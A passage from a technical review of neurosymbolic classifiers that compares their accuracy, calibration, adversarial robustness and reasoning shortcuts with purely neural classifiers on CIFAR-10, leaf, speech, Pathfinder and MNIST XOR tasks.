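| Truck | wheels, trailer, transportation | Automobile |
| Bird | animal, feathers, wings | None |
| Frog | animal, amphibian | None |
| Dog | animal, mammal | Cat, horse |
| Cat | animal, mammal, retractable claws | Dog |
| Horse | animal, mammal, hooves | Dog, deer |
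| Deer | animal, mammal, hooves, antlers | Horse |

Eight of the ten classes have a neighbour one concept away. Cat and dog differ only in retractable claws. The dog's concepts are all among the cat's, so the program must also count absent concepts, or the cat could never score higher than the dog. If it treats the concepts as independent, a row's score is the product of 11 probabilities, one for each yes or no. Ten of these factors are the same for cat and dog, so they cancel:

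P(cat) / P(dog) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to "has retractable claws". The choice between cat and dog depends on that one output, but claws are rarely visible in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. In practice, the network can only learn the concept as "looks like a cat".

Feathers, antlers, trailers and being an amphibian also belong to one class each, so five of the 11 concepts work as class labels. "Is animal" and "is transportation" have opposite values in every row, so one is redundant. The table could therefore be smaller, although Richards and colleagues wanted the fewest concepts that would separate the classes while still being shared between them.

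Some rows are also wrong for many pictures. Female deer usually have no antlers, so a correct description of a photograph of one matches the row for horse. A truck without a trailer matches the row for automobile. An airplane in flight with its wheels retracted matches no row and differs from the rows for airplane and ship by one concept each. Richards and colleagues mention retracted wheels as an example of background knowledge that a picture may not show. Because the training labels give only the class, training rewards the network for predicting wheels on every airplane and antlers on every deer, even when the photograph doesn't show them.

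### CIFAR-10 results

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Corruption success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely neural | 0.772 | 0.127 | 0.579 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 0.196 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=1 | 0.715 | 0.161 | 0.664 | 0.973 | 0.019 | 0.186 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.713 | 0.164 | 0.648 | 0.943 | 0.041 | 0.187 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.708 | 0.171 | 0.646 | 0.964 | 0.025 | 0.217 |
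| Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 0.711 | 0.177 | 0.648 | 0.959 | 0.029 | 0.191 |

The purely neural classifier is about six points more accurate and better calibrated on both measures. It also classifies 62% of damaged photographs correctly, compared with 55% to 58% for the neurosymbolic versions. All the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where residual networks usually exceed 90%, so the comparison may not hold for better-trained classifiers.

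The figures reported by Richards and colleagues imply that three of the four neurosymbolic versions keep higher accuracy under attack than the purely neural classifier, although they write that the purely neural classifier does better here too. The differences have no practical value because every classifier falls far below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. In repeated runs on smaller training sets, attack success varied by 0.02 to 0.13, which is comparable to or larger than the whole range in this table.

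Discarded proofs can't explain the calibration result here, though Richards and colleagues blamed them for poor calibration on digit sums. Each class has a single row, so there should be no proofs to discard, and the ECE gets slightly worse as k rises.

One possible cause is that most combinations of concepts match no class. Eleven yes-or-no concepts have 2,048 combinations, and the table uses only ten of them. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a bird or a ship. A purely neural classifier can give each label a probability of 0.5. The rows for bird and ship differ in four concepts, and a network that predicts concepts independently can at best give each of the four a probability of 0.5. Each row then scores 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and seven-eighths of the probability goes to impossible combinations, such as a feathered animal that is also a means of transport. Unless the classifier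 rescales its scores, its confidence will be much too low.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that a model that assumes independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them. Their earlier paper, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), shows that the same assumption can also cause overconfidence. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. A model with independent outputs can rule out that combination only by setting the probability of one colour to 0, even if nothing in the picture shows which colour is off. This bias arises when several combinations of concepts satisfy a rule, as in digit addition. It is less likely to explain the CIFAR-10 results, since each class there fixes all 11 concepts.

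Less training data makes the comparison worse for the neurosymbolic classifier, the reverse of what happened with digits. These results are for k=3:

| Share of data | Accuracy: neural / neurosymbolic | ECE: neural / neurosymbolic | Accuracy under attack: neural / neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.411 / 0.301 | 0.162 / 0.163 | 0.122 / 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.501 / 0.415 | 0.163 / 0.188 | 0.089 / 0.061 |
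| 25% | 0.588 / 0.516 | 0.156 / 0.203 | 0.036 / 0.056 |
| 100% | 0.772 / 0.713 | 0.127 / 0.164 | 0.022 / 0.041 |

The purely neural classifier leads by 11 points with 5% of the data and by six with all of it, probably because the table doesn't simplify what the network has to learn. With a rule for adding three digits, the network has to learn only ten symbols instead of 1,000 combinations. But with this table it has to learn 11 concepts instead of ten classes, and some of the concepts are harder to see than the class itself.

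A rule also offers less protection from attack with photographs than with several digits, where the learned head seemed to become more fragile as the number of images grew. A photograph is a single input, and the purely neural classifier only has to recognize it. The attacker targets the recognition stage in both designs, and changing one concept can be enough to change the prediction from cat to dog. A table could be designed so that its classes differ in many concepts, but this one was not.

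### Leaves

LEAF-ID is a set of leaf photographs from 11 plant species. Its concepts, which should be easier to see, are the leaf's shape, margin (the form of its edge) and texture. The network predicts one of five shapes, one of six margins and one of four textures, and the program determines the species from them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues introduced the task with 330 training images and 110 test images, so it also tests learning from very little data.

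| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Corruption success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely neural | 0.863 | 0.066 | 0.303 | 0.600 | 0.345 | 0.302 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.818 | 0.075 | 0.367 | 0.705 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 0.850 | 0.073 | 0.498 | 0.786 | 0.182 | 0.275 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 0.809 | 0.063 | 0.455 | 0.679 | 0.260 | 0.302 |

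Even with visible concepts, the purely neural classifier is still the most accurate. Under attack, it classifies about 35% of the leaves correctly, compared with 18% to 26% for the neurosymbolic versions. ECE is about the same for all four classifiers. On damaged images, the k=5 neurosymbolic version is slightly more accurate than the purely neural classifier, at 61.6% to 60.2%.

The differences in clean accuracy could easily be noise. With 110 test images, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about three points, and Scallop's accuracy on this task varied by 3.5 points across the ten runs by Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The result under attack is somewhat more reliable because all three neurosymbolic versions do worse, by 8 to 16 points.

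Solko-Breslin and colleagues found the opposite ranking on clean images. In a version of the task where the language model GPT-4 served as the program, matching plants to leaf attributes, their method, ISED, reached 79.95%. It beat a purely neural baseline by 3.82 points, so the baseline scored about 76%. The purely neural classifier of Richards and colleagues reached 86%. The neurosymbolic results hardly differ between the papers. Scallop averaged 81.1% in the earlier paper, with a decision tree as its program, and scored between 80.9% and 85.0% in the later one. The ranking changed mainly because Richards and colleagues had a stronger neural baseline.

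### Spoken words and their phonemes

Speech already has a set of symbols, the phonemes, which are the distinct sounds that make up words. Richards and colleagues used recordings of 13 English words from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech: the digits from zero to nine, "hey", "yes" and "no". Both classifiers use a five-layer convolutional network on raw audio. In the neurosymbolic classifier, the network fills up to six slots with phonemes from a list of 24, which requires 144 outputs, and the program matches the sequence to a word.

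| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | User gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely neural | 0.862 | 0.047 | 0.191 | 0.664 | 0.290 | 0.065 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.848 | 0.084 | 0.688 | 0.869 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=10 | 0.855 | 0.087 | 0.466 | 0.810 | 0.162 | 0.075 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=15 | 0.877 | 0.054 | 0.345 | 0.849 | 0.132 | 0.066 |
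| Neurosymbolic, k=20 | 0.873 | 0.053 | 0.357 | 0.834 | 0.145 | 0.026 |

The k=15 version is the most accurate on clean recordings, at 87.7% compared with 86.2% for the purely neural classifier. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 13%, while the purely neural classifier's falls to 29%. A developer who chose by clean accuracy would therefore pick a classifier that is less than half as accurate under attack as the purely neural one.

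The last column shows the performance gap between well-represented and under-represented speakers. The gap shrinks steadily as k rises, from 11.2 points at k=3 to 2.6 at k=20. The purely neural classifier's gap is 6.5 points, which is smaller than the gap at k=3 and k=10, about the same as at k=15 and larger than at k=20. Richards and colleagues highlight the shrinking gap as promising because accuracy does not fall with it.

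The reduced-data runs give some support. Richards and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on less data, with k=15 for the neurosymbolic one:

| Share of data | Accuracy: neural / neurosymbolic | ECE: neural / neurosymbolic | Accuracy under attack: neural / neurosymbolic | User gap: neural / neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.446 / 0.421 | 0.115 / 0.162 | 0.002 / 0.008 | 0.050 / 0.030 |
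| 10% | 0.579 / 0.558 | 0.060 / 0.156 | 0.016 / 0.006 | 0.070 / 0.050 |
| 25% | 0.756 / 0.748 | 0.045 / 0.153 | 0.076 / 0.028 | 0.024 / 0.014 |

The neurosymbolic gap is one or two points smaller each time, but the purely neural gap varies between 2.4 and 7.0 points depending on the amount of data, with no clear trend. The 2.6 points at k=20 fall within that range and come without a reported spread between runs. Phonemes may well help under-represented speakers, but repeated runs need to confirm the advantage at k=20 before anyone relies on it.

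### Two loss functions in one comparison

The purely neural classifier appears better calibrated on speech, especially with 25% of the data, where its ECE is 0.045 and the neurosymbolic one's is 0.153. But Richards and colleagues trained the two speech classifiers with different loss functions, so the program may not be responsible. The purely neural one used cross-entropy, −log p_y, which depends only on the score p_y of the correct word y. The neurosymbolic one used binary cross-entropy, which also adds a penalty for the score of every wrong word j:

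binary cross-entropy = −log p_y − Σ_{j≠y} log(1 − p_j)

If the correct word scores 0.6, one wrong word scores 0.3 and the others score 0, cross-entropy is 0.51 and binary cross-entropy is 0.87. With softmax, raising the correct score lowers the others. Binary cross-entropy with sigmoid outputs instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, as *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) explains. It therefore suits top-k scores, which need not add up to 1, but using it also means the classifiers differ in two ways.

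The choice of loss can change calibration by itself. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares six losses on purely neural image classifiers. Five, including ordinary cross-entropy, left the classifiers overconfident in the high-confidence bins, while the paper's own loss kept confidence close to accuracy. Binary cross-entropy was not among the six, so the result does not show which way it would shift the speech figures. Training the purely neural speech classifier with binary cross-entropy as well would show this. The difference in training losses could also affect the attack results if the attacker tried to raise each classifier's own loss.

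Calibration is easier to compare among the neurosymbolic versions, because they share a loss function. Both ECE and MCE are much better at k=15 and k=20 than at k=3. Neither figure changed when Richards and colleagues cut k to 1 after training. If the improvement is more than chance, it came from what the network learned by training with more proofs.

### Aircraft in satellite images

PNNL continued this work on a task closer to practical use. Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, used ISED in place of Scallop to classify aircraft in two collections of overhead images:

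| Collection | Purely neural accuracy | Neurosymbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| MTARSI | 92.5% | 91.1% |

These small differences in accuracy mean about 30% more errors on RarePlanes and 19% more on MTARSI. However, an analyst can trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network misidentified. If the classifier mistakes a bomber for a transport aircraft, for example, the analyst can check whether it got the wings or the engines wrong. That could justify losing two points of accuracy where people review the results, but it would matter less where the system acts alone.

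RarePlanes should suit rules unusually well because its attributes come close to determining each aircraft's role. For *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020), experts labelled the attributes of some 14,700 real aircraft, such as wing shape, wingspan and number of engines, and then used them to assign each aircraft one of seven roles. Small, medium and large civil aircraft differ only in wingspan. The CIFAR-10 table, by contrast, was added to classes that already existed. When labels are made from attributes, as in RarePlanes, a loss of accuracy probably comes more from misread attributes than from missing ones.

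Ly and colleagues also built an automated pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions into a table of attributes and a matching classifier. This saves much of the manual work, but it could repeat the mistakes in the CIFAR-10 table, because a typical description of a deer mentions antlers.

### Why attributes lose information that digits keep

A program can use only the information that its concepts preserve. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the condition for a complete set of concepts:

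I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | C) is the information that the input X still provides about the label Y once the concepts C are known. For digit sums it is exactly zero, because once the digits are known to be 3 and 5, the pictures add nothing about the sum. For deer and horses it is greater than zero, because "a hoofed mammal without antlers" could be either, and the photograph would show which.

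The cost in accuracy is simple to calculate. A classifier that reads every concept correctly can do no better than choose the most common label for each combination c:

best accuracy = Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

For digit sums, this equals 1. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of the photographs show deer. If half of those deer had no visible antlers (a share chosen only for illustration), correct readings would match them all to the row for horse and lower accuracy by five points, nearly the whole difference between the two classifiers. A network trained on class labels can avoid this loss by predicting antlers anyway, which gives the right label but describes the picture incorrectly.

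The phoneme task fits this account. The 13 words have different pronunciations, so a correct phoneme sequence identifies the word and little information is lost. It is also the only one of these tasks in which a neurosymbolic classifier had the highest clean accuracy.

Researchers have studied the problem more closely on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The models in these studies also predict named concepts first, but they learn the step from concepts to species, so badly written rules cannot explain their errors. Espinosa Zarlenga found that a model restricted to 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3%. Both recognised the concepts about equally well, so the difference came from information the concepts left out.

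Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such additional features are often worth having. With suitable training, the model still responded properly when a person corrected its concepts, and a partial explanation may be better than a large loss of accuracy. However, a user can no longer work out the label from the concepts alone, and being able to do so is what makes a neurosymbolic classifier easy to check.

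Even a long list of attributes can be incomplete. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026) examined the usual practice of giving every image of a species the same labels for 112 attributes, much as the CIFAR-10 table marks every deer as having antlers. These shared labels matched annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The bird's pose hid some attributes, and others varied between males and females. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' labels for each image, the best identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models exceed 70%.

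The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per image, so 37.5% is not a firm upper limit. But a further test suggests that much of the higher accuracy comes from elsewhere in the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues limited the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to predict attributes of its wings and tail. This weakens the case for tracing errors through attributes, because an analyst who finds a wrong value for "wing shape" can't assume that the network used the wing to predict it.

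A classifier can use a small set of concepts without losing accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects concepts for each task, without human annotation, and compares the result with an unrestricted model. Across six image collections, the method matched the unrestricted model on most, came within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on which concepts a classifier uses. The method looks for concepts that separate the task's classes, whereas the author of a table like the one for CIFAR-10 starts from concepts that already have names.

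## Right answers reached through wrong concepts in Pathfinder and MNIST XOR

A misread digit usually makes a sum wrong, but in other tasks a program can reach the right label from wrong concepts. Accuracy then does not reveal the mistake, and training does not correct it. Richards and colleagues found this in the Pathfinder task and concluded that classifiers that work this way are easier to attack.

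### One dot in place of a path

Each Pathfinder image contains two dots and several winding lines. The label is yes if a line joins the dots and no otherwise. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and both classifiers use the residual network from the digit tasks as their backbone.

The purely neural classifier uses one linear layer to turn the features into an answer. The neurosymbolic classifier instead uses two linear layers to produce its concepts, here called facts. One layer gives each of the 1,024 pixels a probability of containing a dot. The other gives a probability to each of the 2 × 32 × 31 = 1,984 connections between neighbouring pixels. The program answers yes if it finds two dots and an unbroken chain of connections between them.

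| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | MCE | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely neural | 0.726 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.713 | 0.208 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=1 | 0.727 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.971 | 0.021 |
| Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 0.734 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.990 | 0.007 |

On clean images, the three classifiers have nearly the same accuracy and ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Under attack, the purely neural classifier gets 21% of the images right, and the two neurosymbolic ones get 2% or less. All three then do far worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on these yes-or-no questions.

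Richards and colleagues plotted the predicted facts over the images and found that the dots and connections did not follow the lines. The network turned on facts in the same region for every image, and its answer depended on whether it turned one particular dot on or off. This happened for several values of k.

A short calculation shows why accuracy and calibration looked normal. Suppose the connections in that region, and the dot at one end of them, always have probability 1. If the dot at the other end has probability p, then

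P(yes) = 1 × 1 × p = p

The program passes on a single number from the network, and the last layer of a purely neural classifier produces the same kind of number. Richards and colleagues were in effect comparing two purely neural classifiers, so similar results on clean images are unsurprising.

The purely neural classifier's 73% accuracy also suggests that it had not learned to trace lines reliably. It may well rely on a shortcut of its own, but it has no dots or connections to plot.

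### When labels leave the concepts open

The formal definition of a reasoning shortcut starts from a program β and a mapping α that replaces each combination of concept values with a combination, possibly the same one. For van Krieken and colleagues, α is a possible reading of the concepts if it leaves every label in the data unchanged:

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every true combination c that occurs

The correct α, which leaves every concept unchanged, always passes, and any other α that passes is a reasoning shortcut. The definition assumes that each input has one true combination of concepts and each combination has one label.

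The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) traces shortcuts to the program, the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. A driving task with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" illustrates the program's role. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, and more data of the same kind would not expose the error.

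Training data can cause shortcuts even when the program is as strict as addition. Suppose the only two training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9 and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads these four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gets both sums right.

In MNIST XOR, the number of shortcuts depends on whether the network processes the two images together or separately. Each input is a pair of images showing 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a predicted pair to each of the four possible pairs, and 16 of them keep every label right. One of these is the correct reading, so a network that processes both images together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it processes each image separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 in both images.

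Marconato and colleagues describe a test for shortcuts when a network reads images one at a time. A task passes if different concepts always give different labels when the program receives the same concept for every image. XOR fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0, while digit addition passes because the sums from 0+0 to 9+9 are all different. If a task passes and the training pairs are varied enough, it has no shortcuts, and low error on the labels guarantees low error on the concepts. This guarantee weakens as the number of images in a group grows.

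In Pathfinder, the program and the network constrain the facts too little to ensure that they keep their intended meanings. The 3,008 facts have about 10⁹⁰⁵ combinations, and the program maps them all to two labels. The network also computes both layers of facts from features of the whole picture, so its output for a dot in one corner can depend on a line in another. In digit addition, by contrast, the output for the first image cannot depend on the second.

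A shortcut is harmless if a user needs only labels on data like the training data, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine taking the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and giving it a new program for ambulances, which permits driving through red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

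### Do shortcuts make a classifier fragile?

Richards and colleagues infer from Pathfinder that a shortcut makes a neurosymbolic classifier more vulnerable to attack. Their evidence comes from one task and two trained versions, and they don't report how much results varied between runs. They had no Pathfinder classifier with correct facts to use as a control, so any other difference between the two designs could explain the greater vulnerability.

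The attack ran for only 10 steps, compared with 100 or 200 in the study's other experiments, because the neurosymbolic classifiers were slow to evaluate. More steps usually make an attack stronger. The neurosymbolic success rates, 0.971 and 0.990, are already close to the maximum, while the purely neural rate is 0.713. A longer attack could therefore widen the difference only slightly and might remove much of it. On CIFAR-10, a 100-step attack with the same budget had a success rate of 0.972 against a purely neural classifier.

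The single dot does not obviously explain the difference either. If the program only passes on the dot's probability, the attacker faces much the same target in both designs. The difference may come from the chain of connections that the network keeps switched on, a chain the purely neural classifier lacks. A yes answer requires every link, so an attacker who wants a no can break any link or switch off either dot. This is a guess, and the published results do not test it.

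The counting task is evidence against a general link between shortcuts and fragility. A network with ten digit outputs can swap 3 and 4, or read every 7 as a 1, without changing any count of 3s and 4s. If it reads each image separately, the number of shortcuts is

2² × 8⁸ − 1 = 67,108,863

since 3 and 4 can each become either of the two, and each of the other eight digits can become any of the eight. Adding digits has no shortcuts under the same conditions. Yet with five images, attack success against the neurosymbolic classifiers was lower for counting, at 0.071 to 0.090, than for sums, at 0.104 to 0.113. The purely neural classifier's rate for counting was 0.314. Richards and colleagues do not report which digits the counting networks predicted, but the labels gave those networks no means of learning most of them.

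In speech, by contrast, no shortcut can exist if the program lists one phoneme sequence for each word, because the word then determines every phoneme. Attacks still succeeded more often against the neurosymbolic speech classifiers (0.81 to 0.87) than against the purely neural one (0.66).

The effect of a shortcut may depend on whether the program still does some of the reasoning. A counting network that confuses 7 with 1 still classifies each image separately, and the program still does the counting. In Pathfinder, the network classifies the whole picture and the program just passes on the result, so the rule can't protect against attacks. That would explain why the neurosymbolic classifier is no more robust than the purely neural one, but not why it is less robust. A better experiment would train some Pathfinder classifiers with labels for the dots and connections and others without, then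 attack both groups.

### Certain of the label and wrong about the digits

Shortcuts have a clearer effect on confidence. In MNIST XOR, no amount of training data can show whether a network has swapped 0 and 1. Given images of a 0 and a 1, the best prediction would therefore assign probability 0.5 to each of the pairs (0,1) and (1,0). It would still assign probability 1 to the label 1, because both pairs give that label.

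A network that predicts the two digits independently cannot make this prediction. Let a be the probability that the first image is a 1, and b the probability that the second is. Then

P(0,1) = (1 − a)b

P(1,0) = a(1 − b)

P(label 1) = a + b − 2ab

The network gives the two pairs equal probability only when a = b. The probability of label 1 is then 2a(1 − a), which is at most 0.5. So a network that splits its probability evenly between the pairs can do no better than chance at predicting the label.

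Certainty about the label requires the two matching pairs to have probability 0:

P(0,0) = (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0 and P(1,1) = ab = 0

The second equation makes a or b equal to 0, and the first then makes the other equal to 1. The network must be certain of both digits to be certain of the label.

Training favours certainty about the label, so the network tends to settle on one of the two readings at random. Van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network 20 times. Every run learned the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits. Average accuracy was 99.8% for labels and 45% for concepts. The standard deviation for concepts was 51 points because each run got almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong.

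The average ECE for concepts was 55%, again with an enormous spread. A run with the correct digits has a concept ECE near 0, while a swapped run, which is fully confident and always wrong about the digits, has one near 100%. The labels look well calibrated in both cases because the network is confident about them and nearly always right. Label ECE compares label confidence with label accuracy, so it cannot detect wrong concepts. In Pathfinder too, the label ECE was 0.026 even though the dots and connections were meaningless.

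Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A network with independent concepts can spread probability across the correct reading and the shortcuts only if these readings include every combination of values for some concepts and agree on all the others. In practice, it can be uncertain only about concepts that do not affect the label. Their example is a program that returns the first of two concepts and ignores the second. The counting task comes close to this, because a network could spread probability over the eight digits other than 3 and 4 and still predict the count with certainty. XOR is different because the label depends on the combination of the two digits.

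### The dispute over independence

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) dispute that independence is at fault. They respond to the 2024 paper by van Krieken's group and reuse its traffic-light example. Two MNIST images represent the lights, where 1 means on and 0 means off, and at most one light may be on.

Their main objection concerns the loss. The 2024 paper trained only on examples that obey the rule, using the first term below. The full loss also has a term for examples that break it:

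loss = −[y = 1] log P(rule holds) − [y = 0] log(1 − P(rule holds))

Here y is 1 if the example obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. When Faronius and Dos Martires left out the second term, their network predicted that both lights were off in every image, which always obeys the rule. With both terms, two independent networks learned to classify the digits almost perfectly without digit labels.

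A network without the independence assumption, which had one output for each of the four possible pairs, did worse. For all three kinds of permitted input, it put most of the probability on the same output. Only the random starting weights favoured that output over the other two permitted ones. This is a known effect of training with several acceptable answers. Whichever answer is slightly ahead gains more from each update, until it has nearly all the probability.

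Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic light task has no shortcut once training includes violations. Only two 1s can break the rule, so the network learns from those examples what a 1 looks like, and everything else must be a 0. In the table of their results, the usual loss rewards the total probability of all digit pairs that fit the label, while the spreading loss rewards equal probability for each of those pairs. The sequential network uses the first digit to predict the second. All five versions in the table reached at least 99.7% label accuracy on both tasks.

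| Network and loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: concept ECE | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Joint, usual | 69.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Joint, spreading | 75.7% | 0.8% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Sequential, usual | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, spreading | 88.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

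In XOR, no method can be expected to average more than about half on concept accuracy, so ECE is the more useful comparison. Dropping the independence assumption does not improve ECE much on its own. With the usual loss, the joint and sequential networks were also confident in concept predictions that were often wrong. The spreading loss corrected most of this overconfidence, but it works only with a network that can represent dependence between concepts. An independent network trained with it got 51% of the XOR labels right.

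Each side is right about the task it tested. Assuming independence does no harm when the labels determine the concepts, and in that case it helped the network learn them. But it prevents the network from representing an ambiguity like the one in XOR, where the labels leave a choice of concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues present the sequential network as a design that can handle both situations, but it needed a different loss for each. The spreading loss that improved its calibration in XOR raised its concept ECE on the traffic light task from 0.1% to 15%, so to choose a loss, a developer would have to know beforehand whether the task has shortcuts.

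The dispute also concerns what languages such as DeepProbLog can express. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that independent random choices can build any distribution if the program combines them suitably. In XOR, one could add a hidden coin toss that decides between the two readings. Van Krieken and colleagues agree but reply that published benchmarks use fixed programs without such additions. DeepProbLog and Scallop therefore normally run with independent concepts.

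### Ensembles and diffusion models

An ensemble can represent uncertainty about concepts even if none of its members can. Suppose one network classifies the two XOR images as (0,1) and another, trained separately, classifies them as (1,0). Averaging their predictions for whole pairs gives each of these pairs probability 0.5, and the label remains certain. Averaging each digit separately would make the label uncertain, because all four pairs, including (0,0) and (1,1), would get probability 0.25.

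BEARS, a method from 2024, builds ensembles of this kind from neurosymbolic classifiers. The ensemble shows uncertainty only if its members disagree. If each run has a 55% chance of learning the swap, as the 11 out of 20 runs suggest, five runs will all learn the same reading about 7% of the time.

Diffusion models offer another way to represent dependence between concepts. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them gradually. At each step, it predicts the hidden concepts independently of each other, given those already revealed. In XOR, it could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then make the second digit the opposite. To choose a label, it draws many complete sets of concepts, runs the program on each, and takes the most common result.

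The paper tests these methods on rsbench, a suite of benchmark tasks in which labels and rules alone do not determine the concepts. MNIST Half and MNIST Even-Odd use the addition rule, but their training data leave the digits ambiguous. Each has a second test set that differs from the training data.

| Task | Classifier | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | Label accuracy, shifted test |
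|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 69.4% | 5.8% |
| Half | BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 6.3% |
| Half | Diffusion model | 99.1% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Even-Odd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 81.0% | 7.3% |
| Even-Odd | BEARS with DeepProbLog | 92.0% | 0.5% | 28.8% | 1.6% |
| Even-Odd | Diffusion model | 98.3% | 20.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

DeepProbLog learns a shortcut on MNIST Half, and its label accuracy falls from 98.2% to 5.8% on the shifted test set, even though the rule of addition still holds there. Top-k truncation cannot explain its overconfidence about the digits, because DeepProbLog uses all proofs.

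BEARS cuts concept ECE by about half on one task and by almost two-thirds on the other. The classifier becomes less confident in its digit predictions, but their accuracy hardly changes. The lower confidence is still useful because a developer can ask people to label the concepts on which the ensemble's members disagree. The diffusion model is much better calibrated and classifies more digits correctly, but it fails as completely as the others on the shifted Even-Odd test.

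Its calibration depends on how it is trained to spread probability. The version in the table spreads probability over the concept combinations that fit the label, which requires a program simple enough to compile into a circuit. A version that spreads probability without regard to the label had a concept ECE of 37.9% on MNIST Half, no better than BEARS.

The benefit was also smaller on photographs. In the driving task, concept ECE was 38.9% for DeepProbLog, 16.0% for BEARS and 18.9% for the diffusion model. BEARS and the diffusion model scored two to three points lower than DeepProbLog on the driving decisions in F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

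When the labels determine the concepts, the diffusion model loses little or no accuracy. On sums of two four-digit numbers, it reached 92.5%, compared with 90.9% for Scallop.

### Supplying the missing information

With better calibration, a user can see which concepts are doubtful, but correcting them takes more information. In XOR, one labelled digit would be enough to distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one. Larger tasks need many more labels, and van Krieken and colleagues describe labelling the concepts as the most reliable remedy, but a costly one.

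Prototypes are meant to reduce the amount of annotation needed. A prototype is a representative example of a concept that the network can compare with new inputs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed them as a remedy for shortcuts in 2025, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) is a later paper on prototypes. Marconato and colleagues also list other remedies, including training on several tasks at once and making the network reconstruct its input from the concepts. A second task can remove an ambiguity that the first leaves open. If some pairs of XOR images also came with their sum, swapping 0 and 1 would turn a sum of 0 into a sum of 2, and training would penalise the swap. Marconato and colleagues still consider finding an effective remedy that needs little annotation an open problem.

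### Sets of possible concepts

A classifier can also express doubt by giving a list of possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the list so that it contains the true answer with a set probability:

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the set is guaranteed to contain the true answer 90% of the time, on average over new inputs that resemble the calibration data. The method takes labelled examples that were not used in training and scores each true answer, with a higher score when the classifier gave it a lower probability. It then sets a threshold so that about 90% of these scores fall below it. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is below the threshold. An overconfident classifier can still produce valid sets, but they may be large.

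Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build one set for the concepts and another for the labels, then use the program to trim both. They remove any combination of concepts that leads to no label in the label set, and any label that no remaining combination supports. One round of trimming makes the sets consistent. If each set starts with a 90% guarantee and the program is correct, the trimmed sets have a guarantee of at least 80%.

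On a chest X-ray task, trimming reduced the average concept set from 5.3 combinations of symptoms to 2.9, but the share of sets that contained the true combination fell from 91% to 83%. These classifiers had learned from labelled concepts, which makes the sets smaller.

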